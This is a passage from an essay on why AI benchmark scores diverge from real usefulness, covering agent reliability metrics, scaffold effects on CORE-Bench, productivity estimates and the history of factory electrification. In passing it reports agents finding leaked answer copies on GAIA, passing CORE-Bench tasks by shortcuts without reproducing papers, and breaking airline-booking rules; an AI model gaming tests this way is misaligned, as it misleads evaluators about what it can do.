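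Some evidence also suggests that relative unevenness survives as AI improves. *Cognitive Dark Matter* (2026) finds that recent models got better at long tasks essentially by cutting their error rate per step proportionally, much as extra supports shorten every span of the bridge. But Gans allows for an exception in AI that reasons before it answers, treating reasoning as one more noisy clue to the answer. If the clue has a variance of 1, an error of 4 falls to 0.8 and an error of 0.25 falls to 0.2, so the larger error goes from 16 times the smaller to 4 times. Since many current AI systems reason, the longest gaps may matter less than Gans's basic model implies.

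### How much users know about where AI fails

Usage data suggest that people have some sense of where AI fails. In *Risks Create a Doubly Jagged Frontier of LLM Productivity Gains*, Chawla, Singh and colleagues had six AI models rate 609 tasks from computer occupations for risk and potential savings, and human experts checked some of the ratings. Of these tasks, 233 (38%) combined high savings with medium risk. Such tasks accounted for most of the Claude conversations that Anthropic had matched to occupational tasks, and high-risk tasks hardly appeared. Users may have learned where AI helps, although these may just be the most common tasks. Chawla and colleagues also argue that risks from attackers may persist or grow as AI becomes more capable. If so, firms could have good reason to keep AI away from some tasks even if they knew exactly how well it performed.

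In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (Anthis, Cha and colleagues, 2026), how often an AI tool failed affected people's bids to use it more than which tasks it failed on. The experiment showed 577 people the tool's attempts at ten diagrams. The tool failed on one, three or five of them, either the simplest or the most complex. Participants then bid for the chance to use the tool on new diagrams, with a reward of 50 cents for each success. Average bids fell from 27 cents to 24 and then 21 as the number of failures rose. Whether the failures were on easy or hard diagrams made no significant difference.

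That is roughly how Gans's blind users would behave, but the participants reacted only weakly even to the failure rate. At the success rates they had seen, the chance was worth 45, 35 and 25 cents, so its value fell by 20 cents and their bids by only 6. (They had to write their own instructions for the tool, and may have expected to do worse than the demonstrations.)

Other studies find that people do have beliefs about where AI works, but that these are often wrong. *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* (2023) found that people expect an AI's abilities to be highly correlated, even after they see evidence against this. *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?* (2024) measured how people generalise from one answer to others, and found that when mistakes have serious consequences, more capable models can do worse than weaker ones on the tasks people choose to give them. In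 Gans's model, a better AI can hurt a firm that trusts a misleading benchmark, but never a blind or calibrated user, because neither is mistaken about the AI. If people choose tasks based on wrong beliefs about where AI works, progress in AI may at first widen the usefulness gap.

People who misjudge an AI may also use it too much. In *The efficiency-gain illusion* (2026), participants used AI on simple tasks more often than people predicted they would. They didn't save a significant amount of time, and those who worked without AI reported less mental effort. These users get plenty of experience with the AI, so they aren't in Gans's trap, but they still don't seem to know when it helps.

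## How reliable AI agents are, and how that affects their use

Learning where an AI fails helps only if it keeps failing on the same tasks. Suppose two AI agents, systems that carry out tasks by taking actions such as searching the web or changing a booking, both succeed in 80% of their attempts. The steady agent always succeeds on the same four tasks out of five and always fails on the fifth. The erratic agent has an 80% chance of succeeding on each task. A firm could give the steady agent its four good tasks and leave the fifth to a person, but it couldn't count on the erratic agent for any of them. A benchmark that reports only the average would give both agents the same score.

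*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) proposes ways to measure the difference. (Narayanan, who made the bar exam argument with Kapoor, is also one of the six researchers.) To find an agent's outcome consistency, the researchers run each task several times, record the share p of runs that succeed, and average (2p − 1)² over the tasks. For the steady agent, p is always 1 or 0, so its consistency is 1. For the erratic agent, p is 0.8 on every task, so its consistency is 0.6² = 0.36. An agent that failed at everything would also get 1, so the figure means little without the agent's accuracy. The figure also tends to be too high when each task is run only a few times. With five runs per task, the erratic agent would get about 0.49 on average, because it would pass some tasks all five times by luck.

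### Twelve measures of reliability

Outcome consistency is one of twelve metrics that Rabanser and colleagues group into four dimensions. They took the dimensions from fields such as aviation and nuclear power, where an average success rate has never been enough to approve a system.

| Dimension | Question | Metrics |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Does the agent do the same thing when it repeats a task? | Outcomes, mix of actions, order of actions, cost and time |
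| Robustness | Does it cope with small changes in its conditions? | Tool failures, changed data formats, reworded instructions |
| Predictability | Does its stated confidence match its results? | Calibration, discrimination, Brier score |
| Safety | How often does it break rules, and how badly? | Compliance, severity of harm |

Overall reliability is the average of consistency, robustness and predictability. Rabanser and colleagues report safety separately, because an average could hide a rare disaster.

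The study tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic on tasks from two benchmarks. The models were released between March 2024 and May 2026, so the current leaders are missing. GAIA has 165 questions with short factual answers, which an agent has to find by browsing the web, reading files and running code. In τ-bench, the agent works for an airline, talks to a simulated customer and changes bookings in a database. It passes if the database ends up in the right state.

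The researchers planned to run each task five times, then repeat it with five rewordings of the instructions, including typos and abbreviations. In other runs, they changed the format of dates and data or made tools fail. After each task, the agent rated its confidence from 0 to 100, and another model checked for broken rules. The researchers also turned off the randomness in text generation where they could, so people who use ordinary settings may get less consistent results. The remaining differences between runs came from sources such as rounding in the hardware's arithmetic.

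### What improved and what barely moved

Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker* gives results for all 15 agents, averaged over the two benchmarks. Accuracy ranges from 16.7% to 80.0%, but overall reliability ranges only from 0.69 to 0.87. The table below shows the tracker's figures for Claude 3 Haiku, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.5 on the airline test alone.

| | Claude 3 Haiku (March 2024) | GPT-5.2 (December 2025) | GPT-5.5 (April 2026) |
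|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 20.5% | 60.3% | 79.5% |
| Outcome consistency | 0.761 | 0.795 | 0.829 |
| Robustness | 0.979 | 0.922 | 0.973 |
| Calibration | 0.329 | 0.728 | 0.890 |
| Discrimination | 0.411 | 0.567 | 0.720 |
| Tasks with no rule broken | 36% | 95% | 94% |
| Overall reliability | 0.70 | 0.81 | 0.89 |

Consistency barely changed in two years, while accuracy nearly quadrupled. The table's accuracy and consistency figures fit three runs per task rather than the planned five, which would mean mixed results on seven of the 26 tasks for Claude 3 Haiku, six for GPT-5.2 and five for GPT-5.5. Across the 15 models, small ones were often at least as consistent as large ones. Rabanser and colleagues suspect that large models vary more because they have more ways to do a task. Agents also tended to take the same kinds of actions in each run but in a different order, which makes their work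 harder to audit.

Predictability improved most, though its parts improved unevenly. A well-calibrated agent succeeds on about 70% of the tasks for which it states 70% confidence. But an agent that succeeds 70% of the time and always states 70% confidence is perfectly calibrated, even though its confidence is useless for deciding which outputs to check. Discrimination measures whether an agent is more confident when it succeeds than when it fails, and a score of 0.5 is no better than chance. Discrimination has improved on the airline test but stagnated on GAIA, where it has got worse for some recent models.

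Robustness to tool failures was close to its maximum from the start, but the test was mild. Each call to a tool had a 20% chance of failing. In the paper's pseudocode, the surrounding software then retries up to three times, with each retry more likely to succeed, so only about 2% of calls would end in an error. Agents were less robust to reworded instructions. In the tracker's averages, they kept between 76% and 96% of their accuracy when the same request was written in a casual style.

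Safety improved greatly on the airline test, where Claude 3 Haiku broke at least one rule in 64% of tasks and GPT-5.5 in 6%. The remaining violations are nearly as serious as the old ones, averaging 0.6 in severity compared with 0.7, on a scale where 0.5 is medium and 1 is high. The most common violations are wrong charges and refunds.

The two benchmarks also differ in how much reliability has improved. Princeton puts GPT-5.5's overall reliability at 0.89 on the airline test and 0.79 on GAIA, and most of the difference comes from consistency (0.84 and 0.61). On GAIA, neither GPT-5.5 nor Claude Opus 4.7 was more reliable than its predecessor, although both were more accurate. This is probably because an airline agent has a limited set of tools and permitted actions, while an agent searching the web can go wrong in many more ways. A lot of office work is closer to GAIA in this respect.

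Rabanser and colleagues conclude that reliability has lagged behind accuracy. The consistency results support this well. The overall score supports it less well, because a third of that score is robustness, which was 0.98 for Claude 3 Haiku and so had almost no room to rise.

### Errors in the tests of reliability

Measurement error also affects reliability scores. The airline test originally had 50 tasks, but according to Princeton, 24 of them have problems such as wrong answer keys, contradictory policies or ambiguous descriptions, so Rabanser and colleagues use only the other 26. In Princeton's results from an earlier version of the tracker, GPT-5.2 at its highest reasoning setting scored 51.6% for accuracy on all 50 tasks and 67.7% on the 26 clean ones, which implies about 34% on the faulty tasks. Its predictability score rose from 0.65 to 0.78 when the faulty tasks were removed. A wrong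 answer key makes an agent that is confident and right look overconfident. Across agents, removing the faulty tasks did not reliably improve consistency, since a wrong key can fail the same correct answer every time.

GAIA had errors that could raise or lower agents' scores. The software around the models gave them access to a folder that contained the answers, and some agents found copies of the answers online. A missing component made agents fail every task that involved a certain type of spreadsheet. Princeton fixed these problems and corrected its formula for outcome consistency, which had given a score of 0 to any task with mixed results. The consistency figures in the preprint are therefore too low.

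The scaffold caused the spreadsheet failures, and fixing it would have removed them without any change to the model. Rabanser and colleagues used only one scaffold per benchmark, and they warn that others could give quite different results. Their figures therefore describe a model and a scaffold together, and some of the unreliability could be due to adopters not yet having invested in better scaffolds.

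### Is reliability just capability at a stricter standard?

Current agents are far from perfect on realistic tasks, and two agents with the same accuracy can fail in very different ways, so reliability needs to be measured separately. Rabanser and colleagues accept that this would be unnecessary for a perfect agent, which would succeed every time and know that it would.

The steady and erratic agents show that this reply works for consistency. It works less well for predictability, which enters the overall score as a Brier score, calculated here as 1 minus the average squared difference between the agent's confidence and the outcome (1 for success, 0 for failure). An agent that always claimed to be certain of success would get a score equal to its accuracy. If its accuracy rose from 20.5% to 79.5%, its predictability would rise from about 0.21 to 0.80, even though it was no better at predicting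 when it would fail. From Claude 3 Haiku to GPT-5.5, predictability actually rose from 0.38 to 0.84, which accounts for more than four fifths of the gain in overall reliability. Much of that rise in predictability could be due to higher accuracy. GPT-5.2 scored 0.695, below the 0.75 it would have got by answering "50%" every time.

Toloka, which sells data for training and testing AI, goes further and attributes unreliability to a lack of understanding. Toloka's *Agents don't have a capability problem. They have a comprehension problem* reports that when agents fail at routine business tasks, a retry usually gives the same wrong answer, rival models fail in the same way, and upgrades don't help. Toloka has a commercial interest in this diagnosis because it could sell expert data as the remedy. But if the diagnosis is right, these agents are more like the steady agent than the erratic one,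 and firms could learn which tasks not to give them.

The disagreement affects forecasts. If unreliability is a lack of capability, better models should reduce it without special effort, but if it is a separate property, developers may have to train for reliability directly. A newer result, from Toloka's *GPT-5.6 got smarter then it kept acting*, gives some reason to doubt that upgrades are enough. Four configurations of GPT-5.6 scored between 3.7 and 8.7 points lower than comparable configurations of GPT-5.5 on 711 tasks, each run five times.

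### Work that a person reviews and work that nobody reviews

In an Anthropic study of more than 80,000 people, which Rabanser and colleagues cite, unreliability was the most common concern about AI. How much it should deter people depends on whether anyone checks the output. A programmer can review a coding assistant's suggestion before it takes effect, and coding assistants have spread widely despite their mistakes. A customer-service chatbot's answer reaches the customer unchecked. Air Canada's chatbot wrongly told a customer that he could claim a bereavement discount after travelling, and a Canadian tribunal made the airline pay damages. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that an agent that succeeds on 90% of tasks and fails unpredictably on the rest may be useful as an assistant but unacceptable when working on its own.

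Suppose that an agent does the 60-minute task from the earlier example with a reliability of 0.9, and that a person needs 15 minutes to check its work. If the person checks every time, the task takes 21 minutes of their time on average, including redoing the failures, so the agent saves 39 minutes. If nobody checks and each unnoticed failure takes 20 hours to fix, fixing failures takes two hours per task on average, twice the hour that the agent saves. The unchecked agent would break even at a reliability of 0.95, but skipping the check would save more time than checking only above about 0.987.

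A firm in this position should use the agent with a reviewer and not let it work alone. Neither decision involves any delay, and the 90% may be accurate. But an observer who took 90% to mean that the agent could replace a worker would see a usefulness gap and might blame the firm for being slow. The score is valid evidence for using the agent with a reviewer but not for letting it work alone, much as the bar exam is a valid test of graduates but not of language models. Consistency also matters, because a firm could let the steady agent work alone on its four good tasks but would need a reviewer for everything the erratic agent does.

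It's unclear from data on delegation whether people are responding to better models. *The Anthropic Economic Index report* (Appel, McCrory and colleagues, September 2025) found that the share of conversations in which users handed Claude a whole task, with little back-and-forth, had risen from 27% to 39% in about eight months. The report offered two explanations: the models had improved, and users had gained confidence through experience. By November 2025, the share had fallen back to 32%. The next edition of the index (Appel, Massenkoff and colleagues, 2026) suggests that new features such as file creation and memory may have encouraged people to work with Claude more collaboratively, which would mean that improving the product reduced delegation.

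### A productivity estimate that counts failures

The same January 2026 edition estimates how much failures reduce AI's value to the American economy. For a million conversations from November 2025, Claude estimated how long the task would take a person alone, how long it took with AI, and whether the AI succeeded. If every task is assumed to have succeeded, the time savings combined across occupations imply that AI would add 1.8 percentage points a year to labour productivity growth for ten years. Multiplying each task's saving by its success rate lowers the figure to 1.2 points. For the API, the service that lets firms build Claude into their own software, the same adjustment lowers it from 1.8 to 1.0.

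All of these estimates assume widespread adoption, with the gains spread over a decade. The fall from 1.8 to 1.2 or 1.0 is therefore the effect of unreliability with adoption held fixed, as when the score is corrected first in the invented firm. Because the estimates assume adoption, they can't show how much of the promised gain slow adoption is holding back.

Present adoption does affect the estimate, through the list of tasks. Appel and colleagues count only tasks that appear at least 200 times in the million conversations and assume that AI does nothing for the rest. Including every task with at least 15 appearances would raise the estimate before counting failures from 1.8 points to about 5, a larger change than the success rates make.

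Appel and colleagues' adjustment for failures is also fairly generous to AI. They apply the success rate to the logarithm of the time saving. Suppose AI cuts a 60-minute task to 6 minutes and succeeds two thirds of the time. Their method would count this as a 13-minute task. If the worker had to redo the whole task without AI after every failure, it would take 26 minutes on average, not counting any time spent checking. They justify their method by supposing that workers use AI only on the parts of a task where it is effective. Such workers are much like Gans's calibrated users, who know in advance where the AI fails.

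The effect of unreliability also depends on what else the estimate includes. A teacher who plans lessons faster with AI still has to spend the same time in the classroom. If tasks within a job are hard to substitute for one another, bottlenecks like this can by themselves lower the estimate to 0.9 points for Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service, and 0.7 for the API. Counting failures as well lowers it to 0.8 and 0.6. So failures reduce the estimate by 0.6 to 0.8 points if we ignore bottlenecks, but by only about 0.1 if we account for bottlenecks first.

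The success rates depend on users. People choose which tasks to bring to Claude, and if they avoid tasks they expect to fail, the observed rate will be higher than the rate across all tasks. They can also correct Claude as they go. In the API data, where Claude gets one turn, success falls to 50% for tasks that would take a person about 3.5 hours. On Claude.ai, where people can go back and forth, the trend would reach 50% only at about 19 hours. Anthropic's *Economic Index March 2026 report* (2026) finds that more experienced users are more likely to get successful responses. A success rate from real use therefore partly reflects what users have learned, and doesn't measure the model alone.

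### Subtracting adoption from capability

The June 2026 paper *The Open Source Economic Index of AI Adoption and Capability* plots capability and adoption side by side for nine occupations, and readers could easily attribute the gap between them to slow adoption. It measures capability as the share of test scenarios in which the model Kimi-k2.5 completed the whole workflow, either alone or with a simulated user. It measures adoption as the share of those scenarios whose tasks appear at least four times in a collection of ChatGPT conversations.

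Subtracting one from the other doesn't isolate lag, because the conversations are with older models than the one tested and the units don't match. A task counts as adopted if it appears four times, however many people do that kind of work. Lowering the threshold to two could raise measured adoption without anyone changing their behaviour.

Measured capability may also be too high. Kimi wrote the scenarios and simulated the tools and the user, as well as acting as the agent. When it worked alone, it usually followed the right sequence of steps but got only about 60% of the required tool calls right. In the paper's example of a human resources task, an agent could search for the employee, check her leave and schedule her exam in the right order, and still book the wrong day. A human resources department that tried such an agent and stopped using it because it was unreliable would still appear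 in the plot as low adoption.

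## The CORE-Bench test: how a change of software nearly doubled a score

Estimates of capability can also be too low. In December 2025, a team at Princeton reported that Claude Opus 4.5, then Anthropic's newest model, had gone from 42% to 95% on a test called CORE-Bench in less than two weeks, without any change to the model itself.

### What the test asks

CORE-Bench tests whether an AI agent can reproduce the results of published papers by running the original code on the original data. This is often hard for people too. In a 2022 challenge, researchers tried to reproduce 28 machine learning papers that came with code and data, and only 18 were completely reproducible (Siegel, Kapoor and colleagues, *CORE-Bench*, 2024).

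At the test's hardest level, the agent gets the code, the data and a file of instructions. It has to work out which software libraries the code needs, install them, run the code and find the answers in the output. An answer might be a neural network's accuracy after ten rounds of training, or a correlation shown on a chart. The test set has 45 papers from computer science, medicine and social science. The agent passes a task only if it answers every question about that paper correctly. To allow for randomness, Siegel and colleagues ran each paper's code three times and accepted any answer within the range those runs predicted.

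The researchers first tried GPT-4o in AutoGPT, a general-purpose scaffold, and it solved 6.7% of the hardest tasks. They then spent a few days adapting AutoGPT to the test, adding a check on the format of the answer file and hints such as to install all the libraries before running anything. With this scaffold, which they called CORE-Agent, GPT-4o solved 21.5%. They expected stronger models to need fewer such adaptations.

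### Why every model got the same scaffold

The Princeton team later included CORE-Bench in a public leaderboard covering nine benchmarks. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025) reports that anyone had tested four or more of the team's chosen models with the same scaffold on only two of the nine. If each developer picks its own scaffold, a higher score could come from a better model or from better software around it. The team therefore rebuilt CORE-Agent to make swapping models easy, and used it to compare all the models.

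This comparison is fair only if the scaffold suits all the models about equally well. Results from a test of using websites had already suggested that it might not, since Claude models did better with one scaffold and OpenAI's models with another. *Finding the Right Fit* (2026) points out that a leaderboard that uses the same scaffold for every model can't measure how models and scaffolds interact.

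### From 42% to 95%

In CORE-Agent, Opus 4.5 solved 19 of the 45 tasks, or 42%. The computer scientist Nicholas Carlini then ran the model in Claude Code, Anthropic's own scaffold for programming, and it solved 35, or 78%. The Princeton team checked this result and described it in *CORE-Bench is solved (using Opus 4.5 with Claude Code)*. The leaderboard, *CORE-Bench Hard*, shows that the cost of the test also fell, from $169 to $87. Each score comes from a single run, but a difference of 16 tasks is too large to plausibly be due to chance.

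Carlini also noticed that the automatic grading had failed some correct answers. When the three manual runs gave identical results, the accepted range had no width, so a tiny rounding difference counted as a mistake. Other questions had more than one reasonable interpretation. The team checked Opus 4.5's answers by hand and marked them correct on eight tasks. They removed a ninth task because it needed a dataset that was no longer online. The result was 42 of 44 tasks, or 95%. (35 plus 8 is 43, so the automatic grading must already have passed either one of the eight tasks or the one that the team removed.)

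Regrading and removing tasks corrected errors in the test but didn't change the agent's answers, so a scientist using the agent would have noticed no difference. Switching to Claude Code changed the system being tested, and a scientist who switched could have reproduced more papers.

The size of the grading error probably depended on the scaffold, because an agent that can't get the code to run fails before rounding differences matter. The team had not noticed these errors when the best agents scored about 20%. They didn't publish a regraded score for Opus 4.5 in CORE-Agent, but it would have been at most 27 of 44, or 61%, even if all eight faulty tasks had counted against the model. As with the invented firm, the amount attributed to each correction can therefore depend on which is made first.

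The test also had errors that made scores too high. In *Life After Benchmark Saturation*, Nadgir, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) checked the agents' logs and found 15 tasks with errors such as wrong answer keys, and 20 that an agent could pass without reproducing the paper. In one of these 20, the agent could guess the label of a line on a chart from the plotting software's default colours. Some of the 95% may have come from such shortcuts. But several agents still scored above 97% after Nadgir and colleagues corrected the test, so shortcuts don't explain most of the improvement.

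### A fault in the test or an investment by the user

The first step, from 42% to 78%, is hard to classify. It raised effective capability, meaning what a model can do together with the tools, information and procedures around it. For an evaluator who wants to know how well Opus 4.5 can reproduce papers, CORE-Agent produced a score that was 36 points too low. But 42% was accurate for a laboratory already using Opus 4.5 in CORE-Agent. To get 78%, the laboratory would have to make a complementary investment by switching to new software and learning to use it, and a delay in making that investment is diffusion lag.

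Suppose the laboratory's own success rate was also 42%. Before December, this matched the published score, so the laboratory had no usefulness gap. Once the published score rose to 78%, the laboratory had a gap of 36 points, all due to lag, although nothing there had changed. A score that is too low can hide slow adoption, and correcting the score makes the usefulness gap larger.

We could avoid the ambiguity by always reporting a score for a particular model in a particular scaffold. Then 42% and 78% are both correct, and the first step involved no measurement error. Or we could define a model's capability as the best it can do in any available scaffold. Then 42% was too low, but the capability of an unchanged model would rise whenever somebody wrote better software for it. Either definition works, but a forecaster who wants to divide up the gap has to choose one first. In practice, people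 often don't choose. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) observes that they read the same number as a fact about the model, about progress on the benchmark, or about the agent a firm would deploy. ("Harness" is another word for scaffold.)

The Princeton team suggested two possible causes of the jump. Anthropic might have tuned its newer models to work well in Claude Code, or CORE-Agent's detailed instructions, which had helped weaker models, might have hindered stronger ones. If the instructions were the problem, removing them would take almost no effort, and it would be natural to call the scaffold a faulty instrument. If the cause was tuning, the test had left out part of a product that Anthropic had invested in.

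Neither explanation fits the later results well. On the corrected test, the newer Opus 4.6 scored 100% in CORE-Agent and 92.3% in Claude Code. Opus 4.5 still did better in Claude Code, but the lead had shrunk to three tasks (89.7% against 82.1%). These comparisons aren't entirely fair to Claude Code, which had 45 minutes per task while CORE-Agent had five hours. Five of Claude Code's seven failures with these two models were timeouts. The score of OpenAI's GPT-5.4 jumped even more than the one in December, from 51.3% in CORE-Agent to 94.9% in Codex, OpenAI's own scaffold.

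The logs show some of what went wrong. In CORE-Agent, GPT-5.4 read its answer off an image of a chart in 56% of tasks, compared with 1% in Codex. Reading charts worked well after the code had run properly, but only about half the time when the agent had given up on the original code. Agents in Codex also tended to repair broken code, while those in CORE-Agent were more likely to rewrite it from scratch, which succeeded less often. GPT-5.1's accuracy was about 40% higher in one version of Codex than in a later one, so a routine update could make an adopter's agent less capable. Nadgir and colleagues conclude that the effects of model and scaffold are "not cleanly separable".

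### Evidence that the scaffold often matters little

A 36-point gain from changing the scaffold is unusual. The Princeton team's December results for four Claude models varied a lot even before any regrading.

| Model | CORE-Agent | Claude Code |
|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4 (May 2025) | 33% | 47% |
| Opus 4.1 (August 2025) | 51% | 42% |
| Sonnet 4.5 (September 2025) | 44% | 62% |
| Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | 42% | 78% |

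Opus 4.1 did better in the standard scaffold than in Claude Code, but only by four tasks in one run each, which could be chance. It also scored higher than Opus 4.5 in the standard scaffold but far lower in Claude Code. Using a common scaffold was supposed to make the ranking of models fair, but the ranking depended on which scaffold the team used.

METR, an organisation that measures the length of tasks AI agents can complete, compared scaffolds in February 2026. It tested Opus 4.5 in Claude Code and in ReAct, a simple loop in which the agent acts, looks at the result and acts again. It also tested GPT-5 in Codex and in Triframe, in which copies of the model propose and rate several possible actions before each step. METR repeatedly drew random samples from its results to see whether the differences could be due to chance. Claude Code beat ReAct in 50.7% of the samples and Codex beat Triframe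 in 14.5%, so neither difference was statistically significant.

METR's explanation is that Claude Code and Codex are designed for people who check in on the work, while its own tests run without anyone present. At the end of many runs, GPT-5 in Codex offered further help even though no user was there. METR also acknowledges that its set-up for the two products was somewhat rough, and that they might do moderately better if it were improved. Still, the same model that gained 36 points from Claude Code on CORE-Bench gained nothing measurable from it on METR's tasks.

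Later in 2026, Liu and Han's *What Does a Harness Buy?* compared scaffolds more systematically. They ran seven models in three scaffolds, mostly on repairing bugs in real software, and also repeated runs with nothing changed, a check that most earlier comparisons lacked. On the 45 hardest bugs, changing the scaffold altered a median of 13% of outcomes, and so did running the same agent again. No scaffold was consistently best, but the choice did matter for particular pairings of model and scaffold. The OpenCode scaffold trailed the other two by 8 to 9 points with one model, apparently because it didn't continue responses that had been cut off, but led one of them by 14 points with another model.

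*SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026), also about coding, ran three models in three scaffolds and found that the scaffold explained 0.3% of the variation in whether an agent solved a task, the model 2.7%, and the task 32%. Lewontin's warning about shares applies here, because these figures depend on which models and scaffolds were compared. Including a very bad scaffold, for example, would have raised the scaffold's share.

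Capable models may also need less help from a scaffold. According to *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026), Opus 4.5 scored 76.8% on a coding benchmark with a scaffold of roughly 100 lines and 77.6% with a far more elaborate one. *Beyond the Model* (2026) finds that elaborate scaffolds generally help weaker models more, although the weakest may be unable to use them. But a strong model's score can still depend on the scaffold. On *PolyWorkBench* (2026), a test of long tasks in several languages, Claude Opus 4.8 succeeded 92% of the time in Claude Code and 70% in OpenAI's Codex, while GLM-5.1's scores stayed within a point of each other across four scaffolds.

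So the choice between decent scaffolds usually makes little difference to the score, but a poor match can lower it a lot. An evaluator who has tried only one scaffold can't tell whether it is a poor match. In December, an outsider using a different scaffold showed that the 42% was too low.

### What the score leaves out

Even the corrected score covers only the easier part of reproducing research. Siegel and colleagues chose papers whose code ran in under 45 minutes, needed only a fairly simple command and had already worked when they tried it. The test also asks for selected results from each paper, and getting one result right is easier than getting them all right. In *AI Coding Agents Can Reproduce Social Science Findings* (Alizadeh, Mosleh and colleagues, 2026), Opus 4.6 in Claude Code completed 93.4% of tasks, but it completed all the tasks for only 78.0% of papers. GPT-5.3-Codex in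 Codex completed 62.1% of tasks and 35.8% of papers, although the same combination scored 97.4% on the corrected CORE-Bench. (Alizadeh and colleagues didn't let the agents search the web, while Nadgir and colleagues did.)

The December episode also doesn't show that scientists' work changed. Nadgir and colleagues later ran a small randomised trial in which five of them tried to reproduce results from 20 papers, sometimes with GPT-5.4 in Codex and sometimes without AI. Sessions without AI took 2.11 times as long. The true difference may be larger, because five of the 25 sessions without AI hit the three-hour limit. In 19 of the 25 sessions with AI, a person started the agent and it then did all the work.

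The participants had written the study themselves and knew when they were using AI, and the trial didn't measure whether the reproductions were correct. Checking them would still take effort, because the agents were bad at judging their own work. In separate runs on the corrected test, the agents passed 93% of the time but reported an average confidence of only 32%, and their confidence predicted which runs failed no better than chance. The trial suggests that an agent like this can save a researcher time. But the researchers were assigned to use it, so the trial can't show how many scientists would choose to, or whether journals would reorganise their reviewing to check more papers.

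## Factory electrification and computers: gains that waited for reorganisation

The scientists in that trial saved time without any change in how laboratories or journals work. With some earlier technologies, most of the gain came only after organisations changed how they worked. American factories began using electric motors in the 1880s but got most of the benefit in the 1920s, after many of them had rebuilt around the motors. The economic historian Paul David used this history in *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990) to explain why computers had so little visible effect on productivity, the output an economy gets from its labour and capital, even though businesses had bought so many of them.

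### Motors in factories built for steam

In a steam-powered factory, one engine turned metal shafts that ran along the ceilings, and leather belts carried the power down to the machines. Devine (1983) explains in *From Shafts to Wires* that the machines had to stand in rows parallel to the shafts, and that all the shafts turned all day, no matter how few machines were in use. A breakdown could stop the whole factory.

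Manufacturers probably first used an electric motor to drive machinery in 1883. Early on, they usually replaced the steam engine with a motor and changed nothing else. At a textile mill in Taftville, Connecticut, a single motor drove 1,200 looms through shafts and belts. The mill could now draw power from a dam upriver, but the factory floor had not changed.

The next arrangement, group drive, gave each cluster of machines its own motor and a short shaft, so one department could shut down while others kept working. This typically reduced coal use by 20 to 25%. But fuel was only about 0.5 to 3% of a product's cost, so a 25% saving would have reduced the total cost by less than 1%.

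The larger gains came with unit drive, in which each machine had its own motor. Without shafts overhead, owners could arrange machines in the order of the work, use travelling cranes throughout the factory, and put up lighter buildings. In 1901, the engineer F. B. Crocker summarised manufacturers' reports that output had often risen by 20 to 30% with the same floor space, machinery and workers. These figures were the manufacturers' own estimates, with no control group.

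The table shows electric motors' share of the power that drove machinery in American factories. The 1919 figure comes from *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity* (David and Wright, 1999), and the others come from Devine.

| Year | Share of factory power from electric motors |
|---|---|
| 1889 | About 0.3% |
| 1899 | Under 5% |
| 1909 | 25% |
| 1919 | Just over 50% |
| 1929 | 78% |

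Productivity growth rose late in this process. According to David and Wright, manufacturing output relative to labour and capital grew by less than 1% a year for about three decades, then by more than 5% a year between 1919 and 1929. Growth sped up in 13 of the 14 major industry groups, which suggests a common cause.

But these industries also shared a changing labour market. The First World War and new laws ended mass immigration from Europe, and factory workers' hourly wages rose 50 to 70% relative to prices in about a decade. Employers became choosier, and workers changed jobs less often. David and Wright attribute the surge to electrification and these labour-market changes together, and argue that the two reinforced each other. Neither has a definite share of the surge, as with the bricks and mortar in Lewontin's wall.

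### Was the early motor capable?

Before 1885, motors usually had less than one horsepower, too little to drive most factory machinery. By the early 1890s, motors could turn the shafts of a large mill, but steam was still cheaper for plants that used a lot of power. Some motors also gave off sparks, which was dangerous in lint-filled textile mills. A South Carolina mill avoided this problem in 1893 by choosing a newer type. The price of electricity from regional utilities did not fall substantially until after 1914–17. So for part of those four decades, factories were waiting for better motors and cheaper power, which isn't diffusion lag.

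Yet even before 1900, a few manufacturers ran each machine with its own motor. Suppose one of them had a neighbour who used equally good motors to turn the old shafts and saved only some coal. If "capable" describes only the motor, the neighbour's smaller gain was due to lag, but if it also covers the factory layout, the neighbour had a less capable system. The same ambiguity arose when Opus 4.5 scored 42% in one scaffold and 78% in another.

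The neighbour may also have been right to wait. David and Wright say adoption was slow before the 1920s largely because replacing a factory that still worked was unprofitable. Slow adoption can therefore last for decades without anyone making a mistake. One shoe factory in Maine kept using electric motors to turn long shafts until 1962.

Electricity's early promise also differed from AI's. Sales engineers promised to save factories 20 to 60% of their coal bills, but customers then found that what one engineer called "indirect savings" mattered more. Coal savings, like benchmark scores, were easy to measure, but they understated what the motors would eventually be worth. The concern with AI is that benchmark scores overstate its usefulness, and the history of electrification gives us no reason to think that any particular score is accurate.

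### Four explanations for disappointing productivity

In 1987, the economist Robert Solow remarked that computers could be seen everywhere except in the productivity statistics, which became known as the productivity paradox. Growth in output per hour in the United States later sped up, averaging 2.8% a year from 1995 to 2004, then fell to 1.3% from 2005 to 2016. That second slowdown overlapped with rapid progress in AI. Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Modern Productivity Paradox*, a paper they first presented in 2017, consider four explanations for it:

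- **False hopes:** The technology will never do as much as people expect. Nuclear power, for example, never became too cheap to meter.
- **Mismeasurement:** People already enjoy the benefits, but the economic statistics miss them.
- **Redistribution:** A few firms capture the gains, and others waste effort competing for them. Early uses of AI included targeted advertising and automated trading, where one firm's gain is partly another's loss.
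- **Implementation lag:** The technology works, but the economy needs time to build enough of it and to reorganise around it.

The false-hopes explanation is the closest to benchmark error, because the optimism of 2017 rested partly on test scores. Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite a fall in the ImageNet error rate from over 30% in 2010 to less than 5% in 2016, roughly the human level. They also calculate that AI would raise US labour productivity by 1% if it cut the number of call-centre workers by 60%. They think such a cut is plausible because most calls are variations on a few basic queries. But the calculation assumes that AI can handle those calls reliably, and someone who suspects false hopes would dispute that.

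They find mismeasurement unconvincing as the main explanation because several studies using different methods had found it too small, and because statistics also missed many benefits of earlier technologies. They accept that gains may be concentrated in a few firms, but doubt that competition for those gains wastes enough to cancel them out.

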